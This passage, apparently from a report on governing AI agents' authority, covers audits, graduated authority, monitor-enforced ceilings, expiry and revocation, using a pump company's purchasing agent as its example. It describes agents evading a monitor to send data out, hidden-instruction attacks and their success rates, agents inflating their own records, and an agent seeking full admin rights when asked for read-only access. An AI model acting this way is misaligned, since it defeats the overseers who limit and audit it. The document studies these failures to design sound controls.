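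The pump company could use the same method on its purchasing agent, with simulated suppliers so that the agent doesn't buy seals on every run. An agent with 40 permissions would need 41 runs for each task. The agent would still be able to restock seals without permission to add suppliers, even if it had used that permission recently.

This approach handles rarely used permissions better than usage data does, because the company can test the yearly job in any month. But it only covers jobs the company thinks to include. If the test tasks leave out a recall of faulty seals, the permission to stop an order will look unnecessary, as it would in the usage data.

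### Auditing the record

An audit has to work in both directions. Starting from actions finds those that nobody authorized, and starting from grants finds permissions that should have ended. With an authority register and a separate log of actions, an auditor could proceed like this:

1. Choose a period and list the agent's actions in it, using records that the agent's own team doesn't write, such as suppliers' invoices.
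2. Draw a random sample. Add the largest actions, those that nobody can reverse, and the agent's first use of each permission.
3. For each action, find the version of the grant that applied at that moment. Check the action against its limits and conditions, including any total for the month.
4. Find out who gave that version of the grant, and whether the delegation schedule of that date entitled them to give it.
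5. Mark the action as authorized, unauthorized or undecidable. A missing record makes it undecidable.
6. Draw a second sample from the grants in the register. Add some permissions straight from the systems' settings, because a permission that nobody recorded won't be in the register.
7. For each of these, look for an owner who still works at the company and accepts the role, a purpose that still applies, and an end date that hasn't passed.
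8. Report the failures with their causes, so that the company can correct similar grants that weren't in the sample.

At the pump company, the December order for $1,900 would pass the check on its amount because the limit had been $2,000 since April. The supplier's registration would fail at step 4 because the purchasing manager wasn't entitled to make the September grant. The second sample might include the June permission to send e-mail, which was granted for chasing late deliveries but had no end date or owner.

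Random samples are good for estimating how common a problem is. If 1% of actions are unauthorized, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Random samples are bad at finding a single serious case. If one action in 10,000 is unauthorized, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The auditor therefore also picks some actions deliberately, including the first use of each permission. The registration of the stranger was the agent's first use of that permission, so the auditor would certainly have picked it.

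Many organisations couldn't complete the first step. In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets by the security company Illumio, 49% said their organisations could fully see and audit every action an AI agent takes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). But 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*), so the result depends heavily on how precisely the question is worded. Illumio sells security products and benefits from alarming results. Respondents have little reason to understate their own controls, however, and the share that could pass an audit may be lower than 49%.

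The later steps may be even harder. When Illumio asked respondents for their organisations' two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the fewest of any option. Without such a definition, auditors have nothing to check an agent's actions against, even if they can see every action.

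## Expanding, suspending and withdrawing a grant

By the end of June the purchasing agent has placed 240 orders under version 6 of its grant, and an audit has found nothing wrong with any of them. The grant expires on 30 June. The purchasing manager can let it lapse, renew it unchanged or raise its limit of $2,000 an order. She could also have revoked or suspended it at any time. Suspending a grant stops the agent from using it until someone resumes it.

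### The case for letting an agent earn authority

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose "graduated authority". An agent with a poor or short record works under strict limits, such as a cap on each transaction and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record works with little intervention. Their case rests on four premises:

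1. An agent's past conduct is evidence of how it will behave. Nobody can observe its reliability directly, so a verifiable history has to stand in for it.
2. Supervision is expensive, and a reliable agent needs less of it.
3. Mistakes in routine work do little harm because someone can reverse them. Tomašev and colleagues would give standing permissions only for work of this kind. For critical work they would grant access just in time and for one task, with a person's approval where appropriate.
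4. The principal can take authority back quickly. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell or its behaviour looked suspicious, "circuit breakers" would cancel its tokens along the whole delegation chain.

The second premise has good support, because paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. The third is easy to check for a given operation. The first and fourth have much weaker support.

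Several designs grant authority in levels. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets a level for each skill rather than for the whole agent. At the lowest level, the agent only drafts actions. At the second, a person approves each draft; at the third, a person checks a sample of completed actions; and at the top, the agent acts freely and someone audits it afterwards. A sales agent could be at the top level for assessing new customers and at the lowest for negotiating contracts. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), each promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded decision by a person, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would also require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level.

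### What a good record leaves open

The purchasing agent's 240 orders were mostly for seals. If the orders had all been alike and independent of each other, a clean record would rule out an error rate above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. But if only ten were for more than $1,500, those ten most resemble the orders a higher limit would allow, and ten clean orders can't rule out an error rate of 25%.

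An agent, or the company that sells it, could create this problem deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with signed credentials for particular skills. These would at least show that the purchasing agent has no record of choosing suppliers.

Good work also doesn't show that an agent can resist manipulation. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 attacks ten times each, hiding instructions in material an agent would read. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and paid for the test, which is a reason for some caution about the exact gap. But all of these models are highly capable, and a company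 that had seen only their ordinary work could not have predicted the difference. If nobody tried to deceive the purchasing agent between January and June, its record contains no evidence about whether it can resist manipulation.

The agent may produce the evidence used to justify expanding its own grant. For example, a coding agent can write the tests that it then passes, and a purchasing agent can mark its own orders as "delivered, no complaints".

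### A ceiling that no evidence can raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, would let a good record change how much authority an agent has, but only beneath a limit that no record can move. In their model, a grant fixes three things when the principal makes it:

- a ceiling B, the set of all effects the agent may ever bring about under this grant
- the active authority P₀ with which it starts, which lies within B
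- a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive

A monitor, which is software outside the agent's control, then handles every proposal to change the active authority. Like Progent, it accepts a reduction immediately but not an expansion, for which it requires the evidence that the grant specifies. In both cases it cuts the proposal down to the ceiling:

P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B.

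The purchasing manager could issue version 7 with a ceiling of $5,000 an order and an active limit of $2,000. The grant might state that the active limit rises to $3,000 after 50 audited orders above $1,000 without an error. Even if the agent's software produced evidence for a limit of $8,000, the monitor would allow only $5,000. To go higher, the manager would have to issue a new grant, and she could not exceed the $10,000 limit in the company's delegation schedule.

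Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects outside the ceilings that users have issued. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every effect that the grant protects against passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor's description of a request covers everything the action will really do.
3. Active authority, including any that the agent passes to a sub-agent, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
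4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

Take any action that the monitor admits. By the second assumption, its effects are among those the monitor understood it to request. The monitor admits an action only if those requested effects lie within the active authority, and the active authority lies within the ceiling. In symbols, for an action a in state S,

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

The first assumption rules out protected effects from any other source, and the fourth ensures that the monitor makes these checks. The argument doesn't rely on evidence, so it holds even if every item in the agent's record is forged.

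The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that may edit files and run tests but has no network access. Its software loads a new configuration that includes a network tool and doesn't notify the monitor. The agent then runs the tests with their output directed to an outside server. The monitor receives a request to run tests, which the grant allows, and data leaves the company each time the agent makes that request.

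The theorem also covers single effects and not dangerous combinations of them, and it doesn't show that an order serves the company's purpose.

The manager should choose the ceiling as though the agent had already earned all of it. If the agent can produce all the evidence itself, starting at $2,000 under a ceiling of $5,000 protects no better against an attacker than starting at $5,000, though it still reduces losses from ordinary mistakes. A tighter guarantee requires at least one piece of evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an outside auditor's report, a person's signature or the arrival of a date. A ladder whose top step removes every limit has no ceiling, so it provides no guarantee if the agent can reach that step on its own evidence.

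This is a convincing answer to the problem of self-made evidence. It limits the harm a misleading record can cause, though it doesn't make the record more informative. The principal still has to make the difficult choice of where to set the ceiling, because Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for setting it. They also haven't yet measured how the model works in practice.

### Changes that a grant may survive

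An agent can stay under its ceiling and still no longer be the agent that the manager approved. Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes, shown here with examples from the pump company:

| What changes | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, new instructions or a new entry in the agent's memory | Something different now chooses the actions |
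| Capability | Supplier A's order tool gains a function | The agent may be able to bring about new effects |
| Delegation | The agent starts a different sub-agent | The manager never evaluated the sub-agent |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from comparing prices to ordering | The next step is harder to reverse |
| Trust context | Advice in a supplier's e-mail becomes a lasting rule | An outsider's text may influence later orders |
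| Enforcement | Someone raises the threshold for approval | The protection that made the grant acceptable is weaker |

If a change is not on the list in the grant, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is harmless. The response has to depend on the grant, because suspending an agent after every small edit would make the agent useless.

A company could not detect all of these changes by comparing versions of the agent. When the agent moves from comparing prices to ordering, its model, tools and instructions stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that authority can become inappropriate without any change to the agent. For example, a competitor might buy supplier B, and the pump company might no longer want B to know which parts it needs.

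Changes that a grant allows individually can be dangerous in combination. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a new software component and a settings edit that together open a route to the network. They call this "compositional drift" and regard it as the main open problem in their model.

### Upgrading the purchasing agent's model

Suppose version 7 remains in force after updates to the parts catalogue and corrections to the agent's instructions, but not after a change of model. In September the company installs a new model from the vendor. The monitor suspends the grant, even though the tools, accounts and limits have not changed.

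The company first runs the new model on simulated orders, some with misleading e-mails. The manager then has to decide how much of the old record still counts. The clean orders remain good evidence that the price check works, since that is ordinary code, but they are weak evidence about how the new model will choose between two motors. She might therefore issue version 8 with the same $5,000 ceiling but start the agent at $500 and restore the rest as it builds a new record.

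Mechanics would meanwhile have to order parts themselves, unless the company could keep the old model running until the tests were over. The company could avoid the interruption by letting the grant carry over to any new model that passes a fixed set of tests, provided that neither the agent nor its vendor runs them. But none of this helps if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that such changes may be invisible to the monitor, so the company would need a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of them.

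### Who may change a grant

Anthropic describes an agent that its own staff asked to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. An automated checker blocked the action because the role would have given far more access than requested. Anthropic doesn't explain why the agent chose that role, and presents the incident as a success for its checker. However, the role would have passed a simple test of whether its recipient could read the billing data.

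An agent that administers access effectively holds any permission it can give to itself or to another agent it controls, even if that permission is not on its own list. The ceiling on its authority therefore has to cover every permission it can grant.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "meta-permissions", which determine which permissions each party in a delegation chain may give to others. They propose this because an agent can be good at a task but unable to judge whether another agent is competent or trustworthy. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before passing permissions on.

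The pump company might use an agent to handle its employees' requests for access. That agent could prepare any change but carry out only those on a short list, such as granting read access to the stock list. It should not be able to change its own permissions, those of its sub-agents, the approval rules or the authority register. In *The Agentic Company OS*, agents can't edit the fields that set their level of trust, and the system records each change to those fields as a new version. Zhang and Zhang require that changes to the monitor come from someone with higher authority than the agent.

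More people should be able to suspend a grant than to widen it. A mechanic who sees the purchasing agent repeatedly order the wrong part should be able to stop the agent, but only the manager or her deputy should be able to restart it. However, anyone who can trigger a suspension can also interrupt the work, including an attacker who learns what sets off the circuit breaker.

### Ending a grant by date, by subtask or by disuse

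| A permission ends | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a date | Needs only a clock | The job may finish long before the date or continue after it |
| When its subtask is complete | Lasts about as long as the need | Something trustworthy has to detect the end of the subtask |
| After a period without use | Catches permissions that everyone has forgotten | Removes rarely used permissions, and keeps any that an attacker uses |

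An expiry date is the simplest way to end a grant, and every grant should probably have at least that. If the September permission to add suppliers had lasted two weeks, the stranger's message in December would have had no effect. But the agent could still have added suppliers for the full two weeks, even if the seals had arrived on the second day.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a system that ends a coding agent's permissions when a subtask closes. Someone first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what ends each of those later permissions, and what is always forbidden. In the running example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program and carry the change into a second file:

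1. **Request.** The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests, and asks for the second file. PORTICO compares the request with the contract. The agent's reasons don't count.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO issues "handles", references that each work for one file and one kind of operation until the subtask closes.
3. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the second file through its handles.
4. **Closure.** The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options that the model sees. If the agent tries an old handle anyway, PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

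PORTICO closes a permission only in response to an event from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO itself launched, a signal from the workflow software or a decision by a person. It ignores an agent's own statement that the subtask is complete.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to reuse a permission after the subtask had closed, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten. Since withdrawal was the only difference between the systems, this mostly confirms that the mechanism works as designed. It doesn't show how often agents reuse old permissions in ordinary work.

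In a further test, a model received planted instructions in six cases to reuse an old permission to write to a file, alter version-control data or send data out. The comparison system allowed all six attempts, while PORTICO allowed none.

The same approach could work for adding suppliers. The permission could begin when a part is out of stock at both suppliers and end when the warehouse, not the agent, confirms the delivery.

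### Android's automatic reset

The best-known example of expiry by disuse is on mobile phones. Android 11 resets an app's permissions, such as access to the camera or location, if the user hasn't opened it for a few months (TechRadar, *Millions of older Android phones will soon get a crucial privacy upgrade*). Google then extended the feature to phones with Android 6 to 10 (Google, 2021). In Android 12, an unused app also goes into "hibernation", which stops it from running in the background and frees some of its storage. Android notifies the user, who can open the app again or delete it. Users can also switch the feature off for a particular app (Android, *App hibernation*).

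Google has never publicly defined "a few months". A spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company left the period vague so that nobody could game it. A developer who knew its exact length could prompt users to open the app just before it ended.

Android's rule would not have helped the pump company, because it depends on when someone last used the app, not on when the app last used each permission. The purchasing agent works every day, so it would have kept its permission to add suppliers indefinitely. If each permission had expired after 60 days without use, the agent would have lost that one by the end of November.

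Zhang and Zhang recommend a rule of this narrower kind, which removes any active authority that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since its last phase of work. Without one, they expect active authority to gradually rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence that once justified an increase never disappears. The rule doesn't improve the worst case, since the agent can earn the permission back the same way as before. Emergency permissions would need an exemption, like the one Android gives some apps that companies use to manage their phones.

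### What revocation cannot undo

Suppose the manager revokes the purchasing agent's grant at 10:00. As Zhou and Zhang explain, the result depends on how far each operation has got:

| At 10:00 | What revocation achieves | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has planned an order but not sent it | It prevents the order | Nothing |
| Supplier A has received an order but not shipped it | Nothing by itself | Ask supplier A to cancel |
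| Supplier A has delivered the order | Nothing | Return the goods, if supplier A accepts them |
| The agent has copied a drawing into its notes | It prevents further reading of the original | Delete the notes or control their use |
| The agent has e-mailed the drawing to a supplier | Nothing | Ask the supplier to delete it, and hope |
| An order timed out, and nobody knows whether it went through | It prevents another attempt | Find out, and keep the money reserved until then |

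Telling the agent to stop doesn't settle these cases either. According to *Airlock* (2026), the Model Context Protocol doesn't require a program to stop work when it receives a cancellation, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents and found cases where work still took effect after a cancellation or timeout.

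*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an administrator can wrongly conclude that revocation has stopped an agent's work. The administrator correctly observes that the agent's software has confirmed the cancellation, the server has revoked the token, and the agent's process has ended. But none of these observations would reveal that a queue had already accepted a message from the agent, and a program elsewhere later acts on that message.

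Under a stricter proposed procedure, a central ledger first retires the old authority so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that could produce an effect then installs a "fence", which rejects anything that still depends on the retired authority. Finally, each service accounts for the work it accepted before installing its fence, and the services compare records to confirm that no messages are still in transit between them.

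The procedure has three possible results. "Quiescent" means that the old authority can no longer cause any new effect at the services it covers. "Not quiescent" means that someone has found work still running under that authority. The result is "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting doesn't change it to "quiescent". In small tests without real outside services, the fences stopped late work, which still took effect when the researchers only cancelled the task or only retired the authority.

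If a service offers no fence, no expiry and no way to check pending work, the result will always be indeterminate. The pump company should therefore ask supplier A which of these its service offers before connecting the agent, since the day of the revocation will be too late.

The register should record how a revocation took effect as well as when the manager ordered it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes also recording how long the revocation took to spread, which actions the agent had completed by then, and what exposure remains. The company also has to tell its suppliers about the revocation, because they may otherwise reasonably continue to believe that the agent can order for it.

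### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Revoking a delegation is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the purchasing agent and the repair depot's agent both send requests to the same quote agent, which uses a freight company's agent to look up delivery costs. If the manager withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation to the quote agent, the depot still needs its quotes.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out who should lose authority in such a case. They treat the agents as points and the delegations as arrows between them. Let G be this network and reach(G) the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a principal. If the manager withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are

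reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which means those that had a chain before and have none afterwards. The quote agent still has one through the depot, and so does the freight company's agent, so both keep working.

Two simpler methods give the wrong result. The first revokes the quote agent and everything below it, which would cut off the depot. The second revokes only the agents in the pump company's own records. If the depot had never used the quote agent, this would stop the quote agent but leave the freight company's agent with authority that nobody now backs.

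Liu and colleagues built workflows with LangGraph, a common framework for agents, and replayed the withdrawal of single delegations in them. VERA preserved all 320 shared agents that still had another valid chain, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation preserved none. Revoking only within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects reached a second organisation. The totals include 20 repetitions of each workflow, so they are evidence that the simpler methods fail on networks of this shape, but not of how common such networks are.

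Errors can also occur when several delegations are withdrawn at once. If the manager and the depot both withdraw their delegations to the quote agent, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will leave the agent running, because each check still counts the other delegation. The correct method removes both delegations before it looks for surviving chains. In random networks, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

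VERA assumes that one valid chain is enough, so it doesn't fit an agent that needs the consent of two principals. A surviving agent also has to stop using the authority it has lost. Zhu and Wang therefore require it to switch explicitly to a grant that is still valid. Otherwise, the quote agent could finish the purchasing agent's work under the depot's name.

VERA leaves out the time that news of a revocation takes to arrive. Liu and colleagues suggest setting a budget for it. If an agent performs v operations a minute, services rely on a stored permission for up to T minutes, and the notice takes d minutes to reach them, the agent may carry out as many as

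v(T + d)

operations after the revocation. With one order a minute, a stored permission that lasts ten minutes and a notice that takes two, that is 12 orders. Shorter-lived permissions reduce the number, but agents then have to renew them more often, and more work stops if the server that renews them fails.

### The cost in interrupted work

Tighter control may reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on coding tasks that needed extra files partway through, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. Not all of the difference comes from withdrawing permissions, because some contracts were too narrow and the model sometimes failed for other reasons.

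A set of 42 runs on real software projects comes closer to isolating how much work is lost by withdrawing permissions. Agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when the system never withdrew a permission. In the runs that failed, the contract had closed a permission too early or offered no way to get it back, or the model didn't request it again. Losing a quarter of the work is a serious drawback, although better contracts would probably recover some of it. Much more is lost when the initial permissions are never widened. On the first set of tasks, agents restricted in this way succeeded about 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the full system.

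Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is visible, whereas nobody notices a permission that is no longer needed. That is a good reason to accept interruptions when the agent is restocking seals. It is less persuasive when production has stopped and the agent loses its permission on a Friday evening, with nobody available to renew it until Monday.

An interruption can also leave a job half done. The purchasing agent might have cancelled the order for one motor but not yet ordered its replacement. A grant should therefore state what the agent may still do after a suspension. Version 8 could let the agent check the status of its orders and cancel any that a supplier hasn't confirmed, but not place new ones. The grant should also name who can resume it out of hours, and the company should remind that person a week before it expires.
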